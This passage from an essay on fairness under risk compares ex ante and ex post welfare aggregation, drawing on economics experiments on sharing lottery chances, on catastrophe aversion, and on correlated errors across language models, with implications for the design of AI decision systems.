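Ex post aggregation gives no reason to toss again, since it scores each outcome separately. But it can choose an option that every stakeholder considers worse. For example, both people prefer a coin toss between (9, 81) and (81, 9) to one between (25, 64) and (64, 25), because each expects 45 units of utility from the first and 44.5 from the second. If the welfare function is the sum of square roots, however, the second scores 13 ex post and the first only 12. Each person's loss can be much larger than this half unit. A sure (37, 37) scores about 12.2, so it also beats the first toss, although it gives each person 8 units less than they expect from that toss.

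Myerson drew attention to this kind of conflict in his 1981 paper on the "timing effect". Adler and Sanchirico prove that it can arise for any continuous welfare function that favours equality. Suppose a lottery makes every reordering of an unequal list of utilities equally likely. Each person's expected utility is then the average, k, but every possible outcome is unequal. Ex post, guaranteeing everyone k is better than this lottery, and so is guaranteeing everyone very slightly less than k. Yet everyone would prefer the lottery to the slightly smaller guarantee.

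Adler and Sanchirico accept this result. They argue that each person's preference reflects only that person's own well-being, whereas the planner also cares about how well-being is distributed, so the planner has no reason to defer to these preferences. They add that the option everyone prefers never turns out better for everyone. In the square-root example, whichever way the coin lands, one person does better under the first gamble and the other under the second.

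This defence depends on what the utilities measure. If they describe only how well each person's own life goes, they leave out inequality, and the planner can reasonably take it into account. If people have already considered the inequality and still prefer the first gamble, the planner is overruling their judgement about fairness as well as their self-interest. Preferences that a system learns from people's choices may well reflect both.

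The difference also affects how much to spend on prevention. Adler and Sanchirico describe a city whose residents are equally likely to be hurt in a terrorist attack. An ex ante planner compares the cost of security with the reduction in expected harm. An ex post planner spends more, because an attack would also leave a few people far worse off than everyone else. For the same reason, an ex post planner might support more workers' compensation than the insurance workers would buy for themselves.

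### What full information would show

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue more directly against deferring to everyone's prospects. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired vision (a utility of 0.8). The second preserves one child's excellent vision (a utility of 1) but leaves the other's severely impaired (0.65). Each child is equally likely to be the one who keeps excellent vision.

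The second medicine gives Adam and Bill each an expected utility of 0.825, so a guardian who knew only the chances would choose it for either child. But suppose Teresa could find out which child would benefit. Whichever it was, the other child's guardian would object to the second medicine, and Teresa, who gives extra weight to the worse off, would choose the first. Since she would make the same choice whatever she learned, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine even if she can't find out.

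This is statewise dominance again, but the example makes its appeal clearer. The second medicine only seemed good because nobody knew which child would end up severely impaired, so Teresa can't tell that child it was good for him.

The argument requires Teresa to prefer (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 0.65) when there is no uncertainty, even though the second pair has the higher total. It also applies only when full information would always lead to the same choice. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would want the second medicine if she knew it would preserve his sight and the first if she knew it wouldn't. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their principle then doesn't settle the choice, and the same is true if both children are certain to have the same result. They object to gambles that benefit one person at another's expense.

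They also think the decision-maker's role matters. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Routine screening would still have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that someone acting purely as a woman's agent shouldn't advise her to act against her expected interests. But they think public officials are also responsible for fairness in health, which can justify giving more weight to the women who would end up worst off.

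### Counting the chance as part of the outcome

Broome suggested that one can prefer Diamond's coin toss without giving up statewise dominance by including fairness in the description of the outcome. Going without the good after an even chance of getting it is then a different outcome from going without it after having no chance. If the first is less unfair, the coin toss is better than "always A" whichever way the coin lands.

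Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this idea to Teresa's choice. She would have to compare two impaired children who never had a chance of anything better with one fully sighted child and one severely impaired child who had an even chance of full sight. The answer depends on how much that chance is worth. Under max-min, it would have to make up for the difference between 0.65 and 0.8.

People disagree about whether a lost chance is worth anything. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe two explanations, taken from the philosopher David Wasserman, of why lotteries seem fair. One is that a lottery prevents favouritism. The other is that a chance is a good that people with equal claims should share equally. If preventing favouritism is the only benefit, a decision-maker whom everyone already knows to be impartial has no reason to toss a coin. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't choose between the explanations,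 but a designer who wants to count chances as part of outcomes has to rely on the second.

Broome's method also has a practical drawback, because the welfare function requires a record of the chances people had as well as their utilities. A designer could defend almost any ranking by adding enough detail to the outcomes, so the value assigned to a fair chance needs a justification independent of which option it favors.

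### Who counts as the same stakeholder

The ex ante Pareto principle assumes that each person has definite prospects. Mahtani (2020) argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that a person's prospects depend on how the decision-maker refers to that person. For example, Penelope, a doctor, expects two patients, Alice and Belinda. She knows that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones is on her way, but not which of them is Alice. A full dose of the only medicine is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose is worth 4, and no dose is worth 0. Penelope can give the full dose to the first patient to arrive or half to each.

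| Patient | First come, first served | Split the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith (first to arrive) | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones (second to arrive) | 0 | 4 |

The table describes two people, each under two names. "First come, first served" is better for both if Penelope thinks of them as Alice and Belinda, but much worse for one of them if she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. Ex ante max-min has the same problem, since it favours "first come, first served" by 5 to 4 with the first pair of names and splitting the dose by 4 to 0 with the second.

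Using the "most relevant" names wouldn't be neutral, because deciding which names are relevant is a moral choice. Mahtani therefore considers two general readings of the principle. On one, an option is better for everyone if there is at least one way of naming people under which it is better for every name. This is almost the same as comparing total expected utility. With six people, Penelope could define six new labels using an unrelated die roll she hasn't seen, so that each label is equally likely to refer to any of the six. Each label's expected utility is then one-sixth of the total, so the option with the higher total is better for every label.

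Mahtani prefers the other reading, which requires an option to be better under every way of naming the people. This reading weakens the main objection to ex post aggregation. In the square-root example, the two people can be named the winner and the loser of the toss. The loser gets 9 from the first gamble and 25 from the second, so the first gamble is no longer better for everyone, and choosing the second doesn't violate the principle. The objection still applies when everyone gets the same result, because renaming people then makes no difference.

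Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) do not accept that the principle needs this repair. In *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle*, they propose a solution to the puzzle that they think saves the principle, and argue that even if the puzzle were unsolved, it would have only a limited effect on ethics and welfare economics. Either way, software needs some way to identify stakeholders before it can average each one's possible outcomes. A system that shares computing time could calculate prospects for each account holder or for each place in the queue, and ex ante aggregation might recommend different policies in the two cases.

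### Deciding which disadvantage is tolerable

Both orders face serious objections, so the choice depends partly on what the system does and whom it serves. A designer can ask the following questions.

- **Would you reject the gamble whatever you learned about its result?** If so, the full-information argument favours the ex post order. If the answer depends on what you learn, that argument doesn't apply.
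- **Does the system act as the stakeholders' agent?** An assistant that two business partners have asked to invest their money has a strong reason to respect a gamble they both prefer. A public service that rations treatment has more reason to consider who ends up worst off.
- **How much would each person lose in expectation?** With the square-root rule, the loss was half a unit out of 45 in one comparison and 8 units in another. Someone who accepts the first might not accept the second.
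- **Do the stakeholders' utilities already include a concern for equality?** If they do, overruling a unanimous preference is harder to defend, and a welfare function that favours equality may count the same concern twice.
- **Can the system keep to the result of a lottery?** It needs a record of past chances and a fixed time at which to assess them. Without these, the ex ante order can lead it to toss again.
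- **Would another reasonable way of identifying the stakeholders change the answer?** If it would, the designer should settle who or what each utility belongs to before relying on people's prospects.
- **Is there a compromise to choose instead of the lottery?** If the only options are giving an indivisible good to A or to B, and tossing a coin costs nothing, an ex post rule that treats them alike scores the toss the same as either option. The designer can then use a coin to break the tie, which gives both people a fair chance without lowering the ex post score.

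## What people choose when they divide risks among others

Both orders of averaging have serious drawbacks in theory, so a designer might prefer to follow the stakeholders' own sense of fairness. Economists have studied this by asking people to divide chances as well as money.

These choices are hard to interpret because different motives can lead to the same choice. Someone who gives a stranger a lottery ticket may care about the stranger's chances, dislike unequal results or want to look generous. Someone who keeps the ticket may be selfish or may think that a risky gift does little good.

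### Sharing chances with a stranger

Several experiments adapt the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, had 76 students at the University of Maryland divide 100 tokens between themselves and another student in each of six tasks. In five of the tasks a token was worth 10 cents on average, but the risks differed.

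| Each token kept | Each token given | Average given | Gave 0 | Gave 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10 cents | 21.1 | 50% | 22% |
| 10 cents | 1% chance of $10 | 15.6 | 49% | 12% |
| 10 cents | 2% chance of $5 | 15.4 | 39% | 12% |
| 1% chance of $10 | 1% chance of $10, one winner | 18.2 | 57% | 16% |
| 1% chance of $10 | 1% chance of $10, separate draws | 16.3 | 54% | 16% |

In the one-winner task, where one person gets $10 and the other gets nothing, 43% of dictators gave away some tokens, compared with 50% in the ordinary game. Dictators who judged only the results would have had no reason to give any if they even slightly preferred to be the winner. Some may have given a token or two for appearances, but that doesn't explain the 16% who gave exactly half.

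Dictators gave less when only the recipient faced a risk than they did in the ordinary game. If they had compared only expected dollars, they would have given the same amount in all five tasks. Brock and colleagues conclude that people may care about both chances and results.

A dislike of unequal results doesn't fit all the data, though. With the $5 prize, a dictator who gave 50 tokens could guarantee $5 each, which was impossible with the $10 prize. Dictators who disliked unequal results should therefore have given more with the $5 prize, but the average gifts were almost the same. Among those who gave anything, the average gift was smaller with the $5 prize, at about 26 tokens compared with 30 for the $10 prize.

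In the sixth task, each person's expected payoff was $5 whatever the dictator chose, and the dictator decided only how to divide the risk. At one extreme, the dictator received $5 for certain while the recipient faced a coin toss between $10 and nothing. At the other extreme, the positions were reversed. Twenty-two percent of dictators chose the midpoint, where each person faced a toss between $2.50 and $7.50. Dictators who gave more in the ordinary game tended to choose closer to that midpoint.

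Michał Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec had already run a similar experiment with 128 students in Amsterdam, reported in *Give me a chance!* (2010), which Le Lec reprints in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019). Dictators divided ten tokens. In the tasks with equal prizes, each token was worth either €2 for certain or a 10% chance of €20. The lotteries had either a single winner or a separate draw for each person.

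With a single winner, the result is unequal however the dictator divides the tokens. With separate draws, if the dictator keeps seven tokens and gives three, both people win 21% of the time and neither wins another 21%, so the result is unequal only 58% of the time. Someone who dislikes unequal results therefore has a reason to share when the draws are separate, but not when there is a single winner.

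About half the dictators behaved completely selfishly. Among the 35 who gave something when there was no risk, the average gift was 2.43 tokens of certain money, 1.98 tokens with separate draws and 1.34 with a single winner. Krawczyk and Le Lec then sorted these 35 people by their choices:

- 32% fitted only a concern for chances, because they kept about the same number of tokens in both lotteries.
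- 15% fitted only a concern for results, because they gave almost nothing when there could be just one winner.
- 25% fitted both descriptions, and 28% fitted neither.

These shares are rough, since the groups are tiny and the criteria were deliberately loose.

### Risk aversion and hiding behind chance

In a 2016 comment, Krawczyk and Le Lec argued that the Maryland results don't rule out a concern for chances alone. A risk-averse person values a 1% chance of $10 at less than 10 cents, so a dictator who compares people's chances might give less because the gift does less good. A dictator who wanted to equalise the value of those chances might instead give more to make up for the risk. Freundt and Lange (2017) also think risk aversion could be crucial to how people give.

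Maryland's dictators could also conceal a selfish choice, because recipients learned only their final earnings. Someone who got nothing couldn't tell whether the dictator had been selfish or the draw had been unlucky. In Amsterdam, recipients learned what the dictator had decided.

Replacing a single winner with separate draws leaves each person's own chances unchanged, so W(E[u]) stays the same however risk-averse people are. If dictators then give a different amount, a concern for chances alone can't be the reason. Dictators in Amsterdam gave more with separate draws, but those in Maryland gave slightly less, and the Maryland difference wasn't statistically significant. These games are therefore better evidence that some people care about chances than that they also care about unequal results.

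Another possible test is to make the recipient's existing wealth random. *Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment* (Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz, 2023) shows that dictators who judge only results should generally change their gifts when that wealth becomes riskier. But the proof assumes risk neutrality, so a change in giving could still reflect attitudes to risk.

### Accepting the result

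People affected by a lottery also care how it works. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2006), in *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries*, used a game in which two players prefer different outcomes and one responds to the other's proposal. Players accepted and rejected an unbiased lottery in much the same pattern as an equal division. In a second game, players accepted an unequal outcome more readily if it came from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. Self-interest alone can't explain this difference, because the outcome was the same either way.

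People can accept a fair lottery and still want to change its result afterwards. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) studied views about redistribution after people had taken risks. Many participants looked only at whether everyone had started with the same opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution. This was true both of people with money at stake and of impartial spectators, so self-interest isn't the whole explanation here either.

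Many participants also distinguished inequality due to luck from inequality due to choice. A welfare function that depends only on utilities gives (9, 1) the same score whether the second person lost a bet they chose to make or suffered an accident they couldn't have avoided. A designer whose stakeholders care about the difference has to record who chose which risks.

### Choices that reverse

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, removed the decision-maker's own stake. They asked 702 students at the University of California, San Diego, to divide lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. One of the 20 tickets won a $10 donation. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, and the student assigned the other ten.

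When the computer gave all its tickets to family A, students usually gave the other ten to family B, which made the chances equal. In some versions, the experimenters then unexpectedly told students that one of the student's own tickets had won, without saying which, and let them change the division. If they left all ten with B, B would certainly get the money. The most common response was to split the ten tickets evenly.

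In the four main versions, which involved 239 students, 44% of decisions followed this pattern of equalising overall chances first and choosing an even split later. In another 17%, students equalised the overall chances and kept to their decision, like Machina's mother, who refuses to toss the coin again. Earlier practice with both situations didn't make the reversal less common.

The revision undoes the original equality. A wins if one of the computer's tickets comes up, which happens half the time, and in half of the remaining cases, for an overall chance of 75%. If the computer had split its tickets eight to two in A's favor, A's chance would be 65%.

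The later split, which Andreoni and colleagues call "ex post fair", is different from ex post aggregation. As with Diamond's coin toss, an ex post rule that treats the families alike gives every division the same score, but the students weren't indifferent. In one version, the experimenters offered to enlarge the prize if the student gave all ten tickets to the family they had given fewer. Students turned down an extra 10 cents in 75% of cases and an extra $5 in 47%. Students cared about the families' chances whether they chose before or after the news, but they calculated those chances from different starting points.

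A variant with money instead of tickets is a better test of the two orders. The computer proposes one division of a prize, the student proposes another, and a coin toss decides which to use. Suppose the computer proposes $8 for A and $2 for B. Under an ex post rule that favours equality, the student would propose $5 each, so that one of the two possible results is equal. Under an ex ante rule that favours equality, the student would propose $2 for A and $8 for B, which gives each family an expected $5 but guarantees an unequal result. Andreoni and colleagues found patterns similar to those in the ticket task. Students tended to offset the computer's division before the coin toss and to switch towards an even split after it.

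### A mistake or a rule?

If students regarded their reversals as mistakes, they should have wanted to prevent them. The experimenters tested this with 72 students, who first experienced the surprise revisions and could then choose in advance to give up the option to revise. They gave it up in 41% of cases, insisted on keeping it in 30% and were indifferent in the rest.

The students who gave up the option were mostly not the ones who needed to, which weakens the support these totals seem to give to the idea of a mistake. Those who had never revised gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid confirming the same decision twice. Those who had switched from equal overall chances to an even split at both opportunities gave it up only 17% of the time and insisted on keeping it more than half the time.

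Another 46 students wrote instructions in advance for what to do if one of their tickets won. Repeating their first decision would have kept the overall chances equal, but only 16% of the instructions did this, while 57% called for an even split.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule, roughly that things should be evened out whenever luck has made people unequal. Some students explained their revision as "Same as before". They applied the same rule each time, even though the second application cancelled the effect of the first.

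A system that copied this pattern would offer two equally deserving people even chances but then give one of them a 75% chance overall. It is unclear whether they would object, because Andreoni and colleagues couldn't tell whether students overlooked the combined odds or noticed them and didn't mind. A designer could find out by showing stakeholders the 75% figure before they approve a plan. Those who then drop the revision had probably misunderstood its effect. An ex ante rule calculated from the start would misrepresent those who keep it, because they don't judge fairness by overall chances.

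People's judgements also depend on when the designer asks for them. The share of decisions that equalised overall chances was 34 percentage points lower among students who first saw the task after the news than among those who first saw it before. A system that learned only from judgements made at one of these times could therefore miss the reversal.

The experiment covers a narrow case, in which students divide a $10 prize between families chosen to look equally deserving. It doesn't show how people would weigh a small chance for someone in great need against a large chance for someone in less need. The popularity of a rule also can't justify it. If most stakeholders want a second lottery after every loss, the designer still has to decide whether the first winner has a fair complaint.

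### Language models as allocators

A designer might also let a language model decide, relying on the sense of fairness it learned in training. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on allocating goods that can't be split, with and without money to share out. The models rarely chose the division that made people's outcomes most equal, and more often chose divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. They also put efficiency ahead of fairness. In earlier experiments, equality of outcomes had often predicted people's choices better than the absence of envy. Giving a model a persona that cared about a particular kind of fairness didn't reliably make its choices fair in that way.

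Newer models may behave differently. These fairness measures compare outcomes, not chances, so they can't show which order of averaging a model follows, but the ticket task could. A designer could give a model three versions of the task: one before the draw, one after the model learns that one of its own tickets has won, and one that asks for instructions in advance. The designer would need to decide beforehand what counts as a good answer, because a model that matched the most common human pattern would reproduce the reversal.

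## Risks that stakeholders share

In the ticket experiment, one family's win was always the other's loss, but many risks are shared. A dry summer hurts every farmer downstream of a dam, and an error in a popular AI model can mislead thousands of people at once. The two orders of averaging treat these shared risks differently, and some fairness rules handle them badly.

### Both, neither or exactly one

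Suppose two stakeholders each have an even chance of getting 1 and otherwise get 0. One coin flip could decide whether both get 1 or both get 0, one flip could decide which of them gets 1, or each could have a separate flip.

| Rule | Both or neither | Separate coins | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante max-min | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Ex post max-min | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| Ex post Gini (weights ¾ and ¼) | ½ | ⅜ | ¼ |
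| Ex post sum of square roots | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ex ante aggregation gives the arrangements the same value under any welfare function, because it uses only the expected utilities, which are (½, ½) in every arrangement. Ex post aggregation can give them different values, but the last row shows that it doesn't always do so.

To see why, let p and q be the two people's chances of getting 1, and let r be the chance that both do. Only the first gets 1 with probability p − r, only the second with probability q − r, and neither with probability 1 − p − q + r. Collecting the terms that contain r gives

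E[W(u)] = (terms without r) + r × [W(1, 1) + W(0, 0) − W(1, 0) − W(0, 1)].

For max-min the bracket equals 1, so the score rises as the two people's fates become more closely linked. If W is a sum of transformed utilities, such as square roots, the terms in the bracket cancel out. Such a rule gives priority to the worse off, but its ex post score depends only on each person's own odds. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, attribute this to separability, meaning that the rule scores people one at a time and adds up the results, so correlation between their outcomes doesn't affect the total.

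Linked fates aren't obviously better, either. Rheinberger and Treich recall the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly when one of the four available aircraft has an unknown defect. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but flying together almost removes the prospect of bereavement. But the US President and Vice President travel separately so that a single crash can't kill both.

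### Nash welfare and independence

The product form of Nash welfare does respond to correlation. In the example above, it gives the same ex post scores as max-min: ½, ¼ and 0. Its ex ante score is ½ × ½ = ¼ in all three cases. The two orders therefore agree only for the separate coins, where the covariance is zero.

In larger groups, the two orders agree if everyone's results are independent, because the probabilities then multiply. Igarashi and Oh assume that every person's utility for every item is independent of everything else, but their proof also works if only the values of different items are independent, because no two people receive the same item. The two orders would therefore still agree if Tina and Sam valued each fishing ground identically. The result would no longer hold if a warm current could empty all the grounds at once.

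With three or more people, the average product can differ from the product of the averages even if every pair's results are independent. For example, three people's results could be (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 0), with equal probability. Any two people's results are independent, but someone always gets 0, so the average product is 0. Each person averages ½, so the product of the averages is ⅛.

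None of this applies when Nash welfare is written as a sum of logarithms. The sum is separable, so its ex post ranking does not depend on correlation between stakeholders' results, and that ranking can differ from the ex ante one even when the results are independent.

### More cautious than everyone it serves

A sum of transformed utilities has a worse fault than ignoring correlation. Two people can choose between a shared gamble, in which a fair coin gives them either 100 each or 0 each, and 40 each for certain. Neither option can leave them unequal. Both people prefer the gamble, which is worth an expected 50 to each of them.

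The ex post sum of square roots ranks the gamble below the sure option. The gamble scores ½ × (10 + 10) = 10, while the sure option scores 2 × √40, or about 12.6. The system would even choose a sure 26 for each person over the gamble, although the gamble's expected value is 50 each.

The square root is meant to penalise differences between people. But ex post aggregation takes the square root within each outcome before averaging, so it also penalises differences between outcomes, even when there is only one stakeholder. If the utilities are vNM utilities, they already reflect each person's own caution, and the system adds more. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey considers this disregard for people's preferences extreme and hard to justify, since a concern about inequality gives no reason for it.

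With Nash welfare, the error can be toward too much caution or too much risk. Maximizing the expected sum of logarithms rules out any gamble with even a tiny chance of 0, because the logarithm falls without limit as utility approaches 0. Maximizing the expected product allows too much risk, as shown earlier when it ranked a toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) above a sure (7, 7). The geometric mean gives 50 for the gamble and 40 for the sure option, as each person would.

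### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey's repair makes other welfare functions behave like the geometric mean in this respect. For each possible outcome, the designer finds the level e at which giving everybody e would be exactly as good as the actual list of utilities. This level is the equally distributed equivalent. If the welfare function adds up transformed utilities φ(u), the formula is

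e(u) = φ⁻¹( [φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)] / n ),

where φ⁻¹ undoes the transformation. The system then ranks prospects by E[e(u)].

With square roots, the equivalent e is the square of the average square root. The equivalent of (100, 100) is 100 and that of (0, 0) is 0, so the shared gamble scores 50, the sure option scores 40, and the system accepts the gamble. With logarithms, e is the geometric mean. Max-min and Gini functions whose weights add up to 1 don't need this conversion, because they already give (x, x) a score of x.

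The repaired rule still penalizes inequality. In Mongin and Pivato's example, the outcomes (9, 81) and (81, 9) each have an equivalent of 36, while (25, 64) and (64, 25) each have an equivalent of 42.25. The system therefore still chooses the second gamble, although each person's expected utility is half a unit lower under it. The repair doesn't affect the choice when the coin only decides who gets which utility.

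Fleurbaey derives the rule from three requirements:

- The system respects statewise dominance.
- If everybody has the same utility as everybody else in every outcome, and one such prospect gives them all a higher expected utility than another, the system prefers it.
- If there is no risk and everyone is better off under one option, the system prefers that option.

The proof replaces each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent. Each new outcome is just as good as the one it replaces, so by dominance the whole prospect is just as good too. Everyone now faces the same gamble, and the second requirement ranks such gambles by their expected utility, E[e(u)]. Covering ties also requires assuming that the ranking is continuous. The averaging comes entirely from respecting people's preferences about risks they share equally, so the proof doesn't need to assume that the system itself maximises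 expected utility.

### What the repair gives up

The equally distributed equivalent violates the full ex ante Pareto principle, as the half-unit loss shows. It also scores Diamond's coin toss the same as always giving the good to A, so Mongin and Pivato say it may not satisfy someone who cares about fair chances.

A less familiar drawback is that whether the system allows one person's gamble can depend on the utility of someone the gamble doesn't affect. Suppose Ann can have 40 for certain or toss a coin for 100 or 0, while Bob has 40 either way. The system scores each outcome by averaging the square roots of their utilities and squaring the result, so the sure option scores 40. If Ann gambles, the possible outcomes (100, 40) and (0, 40) score about 66.6 and 10. Their average is about 38.3, so the system rejects the gamble. It would allow the gamble if Ann and Bob took it together, or if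 Bob had less than about 14.

Changing the transformation doesn't solve this. Compare three prospects, each resolved by one fair coin:

| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles alone | (81, 40) | (1, 40) |
| No gamble | (40, 40) | (40, 40) |
| Both gamble | (59, 59) | (19, 19) |

Ann expects 41 if she gambles alone and Bob is unaffected, so leaving the choice to her makes the first prospect better than the second. The second is better than the third, from which each expects only 39, so the first should also be better than the third. But under the square-root rule, the third is better than the first however the coin lands, because its complete equality outweighs a small loss in total utility. Statewise dominance then ranks the third above the first, a contradiction. Fleurbaey proves that any rule that satisfies statewise dominance and respects such subgroup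 gambles must essentially be a weighted sum.

Fleurbaey treats this as a serious challenge and gives several partial answers. The most important unaffected people are the dead, whose utility would influence which risks the living may take. Under the Gini version, though, their utility matters only if bad luck could leave later generations worse off than their ancestors, and avoiding that is close to what people ordinarily mean by sustainability. This answer is reasonable for generations but less convincing for two customers of the same investment service, where Ann could fairly question why Bob's balance should matter in decisions about hers.

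A designer could leave unaffected people out of the calculation, but the system might then rank the same gamble differently depending on who else the decision affects.

### Equal risks and catastrophes

The repair also makes shared disasters more acceptable. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and three hazards each kill one of two people on average. With square roots, a hazard that kills exactly one person lowers the score by 0.75. Independent 50% risks of death for each person lower it by 0.625, and a hazard that is equally likely to kill both or neither lowers it by 0.5. Fleurbaey thinks it is right to worry most about the hazard that is certain to kill someone.

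Ralph Keeney had found a related link in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), which is about how to judge policies by the number of people they might kill. If a utility function over deaths favours balancing individual risks, it must also favour riskier distributions of total deaths, which conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

Two people with independent risks of death of ½ and ¼ illustrate the result. Both die with probability 8/64 and neither dies with probability 24/64. If a policy equalises their risks at ⅜ each, these probabilities rise to 9/64 and 25/64, while the expected number of deaths stays at ¾. In this literature, a "more catastrophic" risk means a wider spread of deaths around the same average, so the term applies even when only two people are at risk.

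Keeney assumed that the risks were independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) show in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that correlation can reverse the result. If two people each face a ⅜ risk of death but never die together, the chance of a double death falls from ⅛ to zero even though their risks have become equal. If they always die together, it rises to ⅜. A designer who can influence the correlation can therefore sometimes have both equal risks and fewer large disasters, but outcomes are then more unequal because exactly one of the two people dies more often.

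Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, accordingly treat equity before and after the event as separate concerns.

### Should a system fear large disasters more?

In an example that Rheinberger and Treich discuss, one problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people and another will certainly kill 200. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would give priority to the first because he thinks losing most of a country's population is far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people. Fleurbaey replies that giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe seems attractive only because people imagine that the catastrophe threatens later generations. Once the calculation includes those generations, he argues, there is no further reason for extra aversion to catastrophe.

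These positions differ less than they seem to. If a large disaster destroys hospitals or leaves nobody to rebuild, the survivors and their descendants have lower utilities, and any sensible welfare function will reflect the loss. A designer can include these effects in the outcomes without adding a separate aversion to catastrophes to the welfare function.

Surveys show little support for such an aversion. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 sets of results on choices about human lives. Thirteen point towards accepting catastrophes, three point towards aversion and three are mixed. In one study of the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the reverse.

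Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, challenged Keeney by asking whether it was better for one unidentified person out of 100 to die for certain or for all 100 to face independent 1-in-100 risks of death. Of the 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death. But when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

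Many of these choices also involve catastrophe and fairness at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In another study, 53 people decided how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, whereas giving all the serum to the northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one respondent chose equal doses, which produce the more catastrophic distribution. But their choices matched their judgements of fairness almost perfectly, so they probably wanted equal treatment rather than a more catastrophic distribution.

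People's choices between risks also depend on how the options are worded. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose a certain option over a gamble when it was described as saving 200 lives, but 78% chose the gamble when the same certain option was described as 400 deaths. Answers like these are a poor basis for setting the curvature of a welfare function.

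### When many people rely on one model

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising, in 2021, the worry that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but still reduce overall welfare because its failures are correlated.

An ex post concern for equality doesn't capture this worry, and may even favour monoculture. Suppose two people each get bad advice 10% of the time, with good advice worth 1 and bad advice worth 0. If they use one model that always fails them both at once, ex post max-min scores 0.9. If they use two models with independent errors, the score falls to 0.81, because one person sometimes does worse than the other. The square-root version of the equally distributed equivalent also favours the shared model,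 by 0.9 to 0.855.

Diversity has an advantage if people can help each other. If whoever gets good advice can correct the other person, both end up well advised 99% of the time when their models are independent. The designer has to include this benefit in the outcomes because the fairness rule doesn't account for it.

Using different models may not provide much independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models,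 even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggest that the problem has persisted. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

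These figures are an imperfect measure of dependence between models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions the test includes. If one wrong option is especially plausible, models may agree on it without having much else in common. Shared mistakes still matter, whatever their cause, to someone deciding whether to give users different models.

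A shared model can also correlate one person's results across firms. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 firms ranking people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used a varied set of language models, around 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would choose the same people. This kind of correlation matters even under ex ante aggregation, because it changes each applicant's own chance of getting at least one interview.

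But monoculture can leave some applicants rejected by every firm in the first round without being worse for applicants overall. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm could hire only one person. Successful applicants did best when all firms used the same model, because they received several offers and could choose among them. People who could apply to only a few firms were also at less of a disadvantage under a single model, because sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase under random rankings. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all.

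### A vehicle that distributes risk

Self-driving vehicles must divide risk among people who never agreed to share it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), by Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues, describes a planner that compares possible paths by the risks they impose on road users. Its principles include the "Bayes" principle, which favours the lowest average risk, and the equality principle, which penalises differences between people's risks. Both are ex ante because they use each person's risk before anyone knows whether there will be a collision.

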